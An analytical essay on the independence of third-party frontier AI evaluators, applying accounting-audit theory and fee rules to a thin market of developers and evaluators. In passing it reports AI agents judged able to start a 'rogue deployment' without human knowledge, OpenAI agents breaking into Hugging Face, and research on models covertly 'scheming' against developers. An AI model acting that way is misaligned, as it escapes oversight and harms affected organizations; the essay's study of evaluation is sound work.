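# Can Audit-Independence Rules Work When Only a Few Organizations Can Evaluate Frontier AI?

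## Who evaluates frontier AI, and what the developers control

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and also do most of the testing that informs release decisions. A small number of outside organizations test the same models or review the developers' safety practices. Governments have begun to rely on that outside work. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

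Other industries have relied on outside auditors for much longer, and they have developed rules to keep auditors independent of the firms they audit. Some rules limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Others require a client to change auditors after some years, or make auditors wait before taking a job with a firm they have audited. Nearly all of these rules assume that clients can find other auditors and auditors can find other clients. That assumption is doubtful in frontier AI, and it is unclear how many of the rules would work without it.

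### Evaluations, audits and independence

In its simplest form, an evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as hack into a computer or help someone make a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Still others examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. The developer usually summarises the results in a "system card" that it publishes with the model.

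Developers bring in outside organizations for several purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An outside organization may confirm the developer's own work, for example by rerunning its tests, study the same question with different methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. An organization in the last role is closer to a contractor than to a check on the developer, although a system card can list it alongside the others.

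*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) carefully distinguishes auditing from verification and evaluation. Verifying means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organization that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that outsiders can trust that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. The paper's definition of a frontier AI audit also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. An evaluator can simply report a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, but an auditor has to reach a conclusion about the company that other people can rely on, even though the company may have reasons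 to mislead them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, the auditor largely takes the company's information on trust, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* questions whether one organization should do all of this. It argues that producing evidence and judging the overall risk are very different jobs, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. A team that tries to break into a company's servers has little to gain from sharing an employer with the people who judge the overall risk. The distinction also matters for independence because the two jobs require different things from a developer.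 The server team needs access to live systems, while the people judging the overall risk mostly need documents and honest answers.

Independence in fact is the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, reach adverse findings and publish them without losing anything it needs. Accountants also speak of independence in appearance, meaning whether a reasonable outsider who knew about the relationships would believe that the evaluator was free. An evaluator can have one without the other. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (one whose staff work inside the developer) comes from the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Accenture's evaluators may be candid, but an outsider has no way to tell.

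The nonprofits face the same suspicion. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly attacked the links between METR, the best-known evaluator, and people and investors connected with Anthropic. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht attributes part of the problem to the developers' publicity. Developers decide which results to feature in a system card, and he thinks they have used mildly alarming ones to their advantage. This makes evaluators look like collaborators, which Leicht does not think is entirely their fault. The appearance is still damaging, because readers who cannot see the underlying evidence can judge the results only by the evaluator's credibility.

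### How far METR has moved since 2023

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023. After some people took this for an audit, METR published a correction saying that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model and that it was not providing meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform a decision about release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a chosen task) and never had the final version, which was more capable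 in some relevant respects.

By 2026 METR had much more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked the four companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

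Outside evaluators got more access in two later projects. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In the autumn METR published a long investigation of how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that they roughly double its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

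METR has gained most of the access it lacked in 2023 and can now publish conclusions unwelcome to a developer, though with some material omitted. But it has no independent right to that access, and each of these projects took place because a company agreed to it.

### The evaluators at the end of 2026

METR had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to its website (CNBC, 2026). Its funding has grown much faster. In August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could now raise the funds it needed but could not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. The Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*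 (2026).

Apollo Research, with teams in London and San Francisco, studies "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) announced at the same time that a separate product team would build tools for monitoring AI agents. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory launched in October 2024, builds open-source tools for analysing models and says it pays for that work with philanthropic money. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

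The commercial organizations vary in size and in what they sell. CNBC reported that Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Goodfire sells a platform for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic come from Faculty, its specialist AI business, and are the only evaluators on this list who work for a very large firm.

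The remaining evaluators are public testing bodies, government organizations that test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Public bodies also have financial ties to private evaluators. METR discloses that the UK institute is one of its donors and that the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks.

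In 2025, the developers' own industry body conceded that few organizations could evaluate frontier AI rigorously and securely. A year later, the best known of these organizations had fewer than 50 staff, while the developers employed thousands.

### What 75 system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the best count of who does the testing. It matches all 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations that ran them and to those organizations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outside organizations, or a little over two per system card.

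Even that number overstates the breadth of outside evaluation, because the same evaluators recur across developers. Some developers also fund organizations that help evaluate them. The funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the researchers found it significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. The comparison with chance matters because any short list of funders will look somewhat concentrated.

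An evaluator can also be linked to the developers through an intermediary. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, among the nonprofit's principal supporters. This need not have influenced FAR.AI's findings, but it shows why it can be hard to say simply whether the companies pay an evaluator, and why two evaluators that look separate may share a backer.

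The mapping captures only what evaluators and funders disclose, as its researchers acknowledge. Developers write the system cards, so the mapping misses any outside test that a developer chose not to cite. It also misses donors whom nobody named. It is hard to tell whether these gaps make the 68% figure too high or too low. Unreported outside tests would make it too high, but developers presumably run many internal tests that they never mention either. The figure also doesn't reflect how extensive each evaluation was, since a few days of biology questions and a months-long investigation could each count as one.

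People outside the companies do test AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar matters, drawing on 248 third-party sources and 186 release reports from developers. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Much of the outside work is possible because anybody can use a released product. Few organizations can test for dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour before release, or inside the company. Most third-party evaluations of frontier AI have given the evaluator no access to the developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

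### Four things the developers control

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as money or as credits for using its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result of an assessment. This rules out the most direct financial influence, but assessors may still worry that an unfavourable report will lose them future contracts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after such a report, "Is my business going to dry up?" The concern is greatest for firms that depend on fees. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work.

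**Access to models.** SecureBio published details of its test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got only four and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's written policy promises to work with third parties only "when available and feasible", and only if OpenAI first decides that a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policy at 25% on having third parties replicate evaluations.

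METR's website lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations since March 2023 and marks each as a partnership or as work with no company involvement. Only three are marked as having no company involvement, and all three concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose Chinese developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). All the listed work on models with private weights was done with the developer's cooperation.

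Outside evaluators can still depend on a developer's computing power when a model's weights are downloadable, as OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss showed. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further for biology or hacking. It had to do that training itself, at a scale it judged to require infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". It therefore asked outside assessors, including METR, to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment. The review was useful, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response, but the assessors were checking an experiment that only OpenAI could run. The dependence is plainer in everyday testing. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time that they provide.

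**Expertise.** Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned how at a developer. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, was a research scientist at OpenAI (SCAI, *Jacob Steinhardt*). Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI audits. The developers can also hire these people back or buy the organizations they work for. The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down (relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire is one of the four organizations that OpenAI signed up as independent assessors in November 2026.

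An evaluator can refuse developers' money and still depend on them for model access and computing. METR has refused such payment, but it acknowledged in one of its reports that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

### Why a thin market differs from a concentrated one

A thin market has so few buyers and sellers that neither side can easily replace the other, whereas in ordinary concentration only one side is scarce. Company auditing is a familiar example of ordinary concentration. A handful of large accounting firms audit most big listed companies, so a company that quarrels with its auditor has few alternatives. The accounting firm as a whole depends less on the client, because it has hundreds of others and will usually survive losing one.

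A frontier AI evaluator cannot spread its risk that way. Of METR's 19 partnership entries, 18 concern only OpenAI, Anthropic, or both. If both companies stopped cooperating, no similar client could replace them. But the developers also have few alternatives. When OpenAI needed credible outsiders in November 2026, after months of bad publicity, it turned to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR had been testing OpenAI's models since GPT-4, and Apollo had reported on the company's 2024 model o1.

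Developers seem to have the stronger bargaining position because they would lose less than the evaluators if the two sides stopped working together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's four days support him, though the terms METR won in 2026 suggest that "all" is too strong. A developer without METR's report loses some credibility but can still release its model, because no law in force requires an outside evaluation. METR cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's consent. The developers' position will change in 2028, when the Illinois law will require the largest of them to have an auditor. But the law does not require that auditor to be one of the specialists, and a big consulting firm would presumably take the work.

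Developers and evaluators depend on each other, and it is unclear how this affects candour. It may protect evaluators, since a developer that drives METR away after a harsh report has few other respected evaluators to turn to. It may also give both sides a reason to go easy on each other, because each expects to need the other again for the next model.

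## How dependence on a developer can soften a finding

Company auditors also depend on the firms whose accounts they check. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained where that dependence comes from and what might offset it. As Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, her argument starts from the cost of getting to know a new client.

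An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Firms competing for the client therefore bid below cost for the first year, a practice known as low balling, and recover the loss later. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $120,000 in the first year and $100,000 a year after that. A firm might charge $100,000 in the first year and $105,000 in each of the next four to break even over five years. After one year it has lost $20,000 and will recover the money only if the client stays. The auditor then has a reason to overlook a problem, which the client can exploit.

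The auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest. If it covers up for one client and somebody finds out, the others may leave, taking their future fees with them. DeAngelo's theory treats that future income as collateral. A firm with hundreds of clients has put up far more collateral than a firm with three, so larger firms should be more independent.

In a second paper, *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An AI evaluator needs access to discover a problem, but that need may also discourage it from reporting one.

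Simunic and Stein doubted the theory because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and because they found the link between an auditor's collateral and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. The first objection matters less for AI evaluators. METR charges developers nothing, so it has no early losses to recover from them. Its relationships with them are valuable because it cannot get unreleased models anywhere else, and any benefit that an evaluator cannot replace gives the developer the same kind of leverage.

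Some evidence from auditing supports the idea of collateral. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the local offices of the five biggest accounting firms. No client accounted for 0.2% of the sales that one of these firms audited nationally, but the average client accounted for around 8% of the sales that its local office audited. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, offices were more likely to give a "going concern" warning to those that were large relative to their other clients. Such a warning means that the auditor seriously doubts the company will last another year.

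Reynolds and Francis think that the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fear of losing fees. By their estimate, a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have claimed more than any of the five firms earned in a year. It is hard to see who could bring a comparable suit against an AI evaluator today. Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, and Enron collapsed the following year. One case doesn't refute a finding about averages, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had many other clients to lose, and that risk didn't keep it independent.

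### A simple condition

DeAngelo's trade-off suggests a simple condition. An evaluator is tempted to soften a finding when

p × V > q × R

V is the continuation value, the total value of the fees, access, research and careers the evaluator expects to gain from keeping its relationship with the developer. p is the added chance that the relationship ends if the evaluator reports an adverse finding instead of a softened one. q is the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and R is what the evaluator would then lose, including other clients, donors and its reputation.

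The numbers below are illustrative and have no particular unit. The relationship is worth 10 to the evaluator, 3 from fees and 7 from access. An adverse finding adds a 50% chance of losing the relationship, and the expected loss from exposure (q × R) is 3.

| Situation | p × V | q × R | Tempted to soften? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and access both at stake | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 3 | Yes |
| No fees | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
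| Fees remain, but guaranteed access cuts p to 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3 | No |

Removing the fees is not enough here because access makes up most of the value. It would be enough if access were worth less than 6. The last row assumes that the guarantee makes the fees safer as well as the access. If the developer could still cancel the fees as easily as before, the temptation would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.9, just below the cost of exposure.

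Discussions of evaluators' independence often concentrate on money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines "evaluator capture" as the risk that dependence on revenue from developers will erode the evaluator's role. The paper simulates a market in which the evaluator becomes a company that collects fees. In the two runs that used language models, this change favoured whichever developer was best placed to fill the extra leaderboard slots, although the researchers had expected it to favour developers that invested in safety. Two runs are far too few to support conclusions about real evaluators. A definition based on revenue would also miss METR, which refuses money even from developers' employees, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports, but still needs the developers' models.

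For Accenture, V includes the fee for evaluating Anthropic and its other business with the company. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could put that business at risk too.

### What a thin market changes

A market with few evaluators and few developers affects every term. R is smaller because the evaluator has fewer other clients to lose. METR, whose partnerships are almost all with OpenAI and Anthropic, has little of the collateral that protects a big accounting firm, though a scandal could drive away its donors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks of trade secrets. Such a rule would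 leave evaluators with even less collateral, since each might have only one client.

V is larger because the evaluator cannot replace the relationship. For a new evaluator, V may also include the prospect of gaining control over what it publishes. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before have that control, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while they establish a working relationship. A new firm that wants the same control has an extra reason to avoid an early dispute.

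Thinness also lowers q, since few other organizations have the access to repeat a test and contradict the result. Employees might notice that a report leaves something out, but they may be reluctant to say so. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. If he is right, evaluators have lost a source of information, and employees are less likely to tell the public when an evaluator's report leaves something out.

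But p should be lower in a thin market, because the developer can't easily find another evaluator that people trust. If OpenAI dropped METR after a critical report, journalists would ask why. The threat is more serious for people whose absence few would notice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer can also punish an evaluator without ending the relationship, for instance by allowing fewer days for the next test, which would attract much less attention.

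So a thin market increases the temptation to soften a finding through three of the terms and reduces it through p. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, since a developer that drops an evaluator over its findings is unlikely to say why. The protection is probably greatest for a famous evaluator whose client badly needs credibility, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and weakest for a new firm that the developer could replace with another new firm.

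### Softening without bad faith

An evaluator can soften a finding without deciding to, but the condition treats softening as a decision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, criticise economic models of auditing, including DeAngelo's, for assuming that auditors choose between an honest audit and collusion. They argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and that unconscious bias is much more common. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and scrutinise contrary evidence more closely, while sincerely believing they are being fair.

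Moore and colleagues think auditors are especially exposed to bias because they mostly approve or reject accounts the client has drawn up, and people are readier to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. They also describe how small concessions can grow. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, then something slightly worse the next, partly to justify the earlier decision. By the third year it may be approving a clear violation to avoid admitting the first two mistakes. Objecting can anger the client immediately, while the penalties for letting violations pass are distant and uncertain.

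Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether 139 professional auditors would judge a company's accounting more favorably if told that the company had hired them. Each auditor judged five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. This difference appeared even though the auditors had good reason to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form described the study as being about independence and bias.

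In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each then gave a private valuation, with a cash reward for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought their valuations were about $130,000 too low, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

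The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents, giving some a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some the hope of future business from the buyer or seller. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. This suggests that a fixed fee, or no fee at all, may leave much of the bias in place. But there were only nine or ten agents for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The agents also started out as advocates for one side, which an evaluator is not supposed to be.

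Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher and critic of this work, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. But Moore and colleagues had acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

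In AI evaluation, unconscious softening would be hard to spot. An evaluator might not ask for training records because it expects the developer to refuse, which narrows the work before any negotiation. It might run the experiments its existing access allows and leave the more awkward questions untested. In its report, it might write "we found no evidence of sabotage" instead of "our tests could have missed sabotage", because the first sounds more reassuring and both may be true. Review by the developer can encourage this caution. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that overly restrictive review terms could discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

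Shared assumptions can also soften a finding. Many evaluators used to work at developers, and they may agree with their former colleagues about which risks are serious and what counts as adequate evidence. If both sides think a danger is years away, neither may test for it.

In all of these cases q is close to zero, because a reader of the report can't tell that a test wasn't run. Raising R would do little to prevent this kind of softening, because the evaluator doesn't know it is doing it.

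### The argument that evaluators serve the developers

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think evaluation organizations have become useful mainly to the companies they test. In their view, donors and taxpayers pay for testing that developers get for free, while the developers decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. The developers can then point to the outside testing as a sign of responsibility.

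The campaigners also object that this lets a developer carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. They think the developer should have to show that its work is safe. They add that an evaluation reduces risk only if somebody has to act on it, and that evaluators have drawn money and talented people away from the campaign for laws that would require such action.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument. It points out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or merely invites one in. It warns that as evaluation on these terms becomes normal, people may come to think that independent evaluation exists to meet developers' needs.

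*Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by the evaluator Apollo Research, acknowledged that outside auditors have "some perverse incentives" and said that their recommendations need a regulator's backing. It still argued that outsiders have better incentives than a developer's own staff, who may go easy on a model to avoid slowing down their colleagues. That argument is weaker for embedded evaluators, who work alongside the developer's staff every day.

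Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators are unlikely to require tests that nobody knows how to run, so the methods have to come first. They point to the United States, which regulated medicines more weakly for decades before requiring manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that their drugs worked. Events have partly supported their argument. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for external evaluation, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But requiring an audit is much weaker than blocking a release after a bad result, which is closer to what the campaigners want.

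The two sides also disagree about personal ties. Critics point to evaluators' staff who have worked at developers, and to friendships between evaluators' and developers' staff. Defenders say some overlap is inevitable in a small field and that people should judge evaluators by their conduct. Critics answer that bad conduct is slow to document and easy to hide, so the ties are worth knowing about even though they are weak evidence.

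The evidence is mixed on whether dependence changes how evaluators behave. Some critics report that insiders say they cannot criticise developers publicly without losing model access, but these accounts are anonymous and second-hand. METR has acknowledged an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, but its published warning about rogue deployments is hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluators simply do what developers want. It is harder to dismiss the milder claim that dependence shapes which questions evaluators ask.

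### Where the condition fails

The condition uses a single p for every adverse finding, although developers do not mind all adverse findings equally. A mildly alarming result can make a developer look open and its model look powerful, so reporting one may help the evaluator's relationship with the developer. The temptation to soften a finding should be greatest when it could delay a release or bring in regulators.

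Some incentives also push evaluators towards alarm. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised the tests used to detect scheming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. The criticism covered the whole field, including research by developers, so it is weak evidence about outside evaluators in particular. Still, an evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe may find a frightening result easier to publish than a dull one, and the condition does not account for this.

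The condition also fits a nonprofit with a mission poorly. An accounting firm keeps a client for the income, but METR wants access so that it can find dangers and tell people about them. Hiding a serious danger to keep its access would defeat that purpose. METR's staff and donors would probably object too, which makes R large.

However, a mission can also give an evaluator a good excuse to soften a finding. Suppose an evaluator finds something moderately worrying in this year's model and expects next year's to be far more dangerous. It might sincerely conclude that the public is better off if it words this report gently and keeps its access to the company. It could reason the same way next year about the model after that. An evaluator that cared only about fees would not have this argument, and would find it harder to think of softening its report as responsible.

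Some evaluators can avoid most of this by needing less from developers. A LessWrong commenter described the assessor's position as a choice between losing access and losing integrity. Buck, who wrote the post, agreed the tension was concerning but said his organization, Redwood Research, was mostly not in that position. He said being cut off by the developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can do much of its research without an official relationship, so its V is small. But it could join the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed.

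## Fee caps, pooled funds and donated money

An evaluator that doesn't depend on a developer's fees has one less reason to please it. Accountants limit the share of a firm's income that comes from any one client. Anthropic says that evaluators should eventually draw on pooled or government money, and METR already runs on donations. All three approaches reduce V, the value to the evaluator of its relationship with the developer, by changing who pays. They differ greatly in how well they work when the market has only a few developers.

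### The accountants' 15% threshold

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for accountants around the world. Its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) accepts the usual arrangement, in which a company negotiates with its auditor and pays it, but acknowledges that this gives the auditor a financial interest in keeping the client happy.

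The strictest limits apply to "public interest entities", which in the 2025 edition of the IESBA code include listed companies, banks and insurers. If such a client supplies more than 15% of an accounting firm's total fees, including consulting fees, for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If it would, the firm must arrange the review before issuing the second year's opinion. If the client stays above 15% for five years, the firm must resign. The 15% figure isn't a true cap, because a firm with adequate safeguards can earn well over 15% of its fees from one client for up to five years.

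For all other clients, the threshold is 30% for five consecutive years. Crossing it can lead to an outside review but does not automatically require the auditor to resign. A privately held AI developer would fall into this group unless a regulator or the auditor chose to treat it as a public interest entity. The stricter threshold seems the better model for frontier AI, because a problem the evaluator missed could harm people with no stake in the company.

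If an evaluator has m clients that pay equal amounts, each supplies 1/m of its income. Six clients would each supply about 16.7%, so the evaluator needs at least seven to stay within a 15% cap. Few frontier developers exist, and an evaluator with n developers as clients, where n is less than seven, has to earn at least 1 − 0.15n of its income elsewhere, even if each developer pays the maximum.

| Developers paying the maximum | Income needed from elsewhere at 15% | Income needed from elsewhere at 30% |
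|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | None |
| 7 | None | None |

Seven clients are enough only if they pay roughly the same. If one pays twice as much as each of the others, it supplies a quarter of the total. For every dollar from a client at the limit, other sources must provide about $5.67.

A new evaluator would break the limit with its first contract, since its first client supplies all of its income. The code's five years would give it time to find other clients, if any existed. A firm may stay on after the fifth year if a regulator or professional body agrees that this serves the public interest and an outside accountant reviews each audit before the firm issues its opinion. IESBA gives the lack of viable alternative firms as a possible reason for staying on. That reason would apply to a large share of the work in frontier AI, so evaluators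 would seldom have to resign.

That leaves the outside review, which may be the more useful part of the rule. A reviewer could work mainly from the evaluator's records without repeating the tests, although the developer would still have to let a second organization see confidential material. But the obvious reviewers are other specialists, who depend on the same developers for work. Joint audits have a similar problem. The code lets a second audit firm stand in for the outside reviewer only if the client's fees exceed the threshold at just one of the two firms, so two specialists that both depended on fees from OpenAI and Anthropic would not qualify. A public testing body could review the work without depending on fees.

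The ban on contingent fees, meaning fees that depend on the result, is much easier to transfer to AI evaluation. It works however many clients an evaluator has, and OpenAI already says that what it pays its assessors doesn't depend on the result.

### Where the other income would come from

An evaluator that needs 55% of its income from elsewhere could sell tests to companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Miles Brundage of AVERI expects insurers to create some of this demand. He thinks they could require independent evaluations before covering businesses that rely heavily on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These customers have little reason to want a flattering result, because they bear the loss if a model fails.

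But they may not want the same tests. A bank needs to know whether a released model handles its documents correctly, and has less use for a study of whether an unreleased model could sabotage its developer's research. An evaluator that earned most of its income from banks might meet the 15% threshold but put its best people on work that has little to do with frontier risks.

Government contracts would fit the work better. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It suggested this support could include computing power and help getting access to systems, which matter more than cash to many evaluators. A government that funds evaluators has its own conflict of interest if it is also trying to attract AI companies or buys their products.

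Some other income comes from many customers but still depends on one developer. An evaluator might earn 85% of its revenue from hundreds of businesses that pay it to install one developer's models. No single customer would matter much, but a damaging report about that developer could drive many of them away at once. The 15% threshold would not capture this risk because it applies only to what the audited client pays.

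### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Under the agreement Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026, Accenture's embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Accenture described the investment more broadly, as money for AI safety, so it is unclear how much will go to evaluation.

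Anthropic pays Accenture directly but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that position to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that, until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different arrangements. It was also discussing a pilot that METR would pay for. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers too.

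Accenture would pass the accountants' test easily. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, far below the 15% limit. A specialist nonprofit that accepted the same $200 million would need a total income of more than $1.3 billion to stay within the limit. The threshold therefore favours very large firms, regardless of how much they know about frontier models.

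The share could be much higher at Faculty, which leads the work, as local offices in Reynolds and Francis's study depended more on their clients than the national firms did. The IESBA code covers this risk, and one of its suggested safeguards is that a partner's pay should not depend significantly on one client's fees. But it sets no percentage for an office or a partner.

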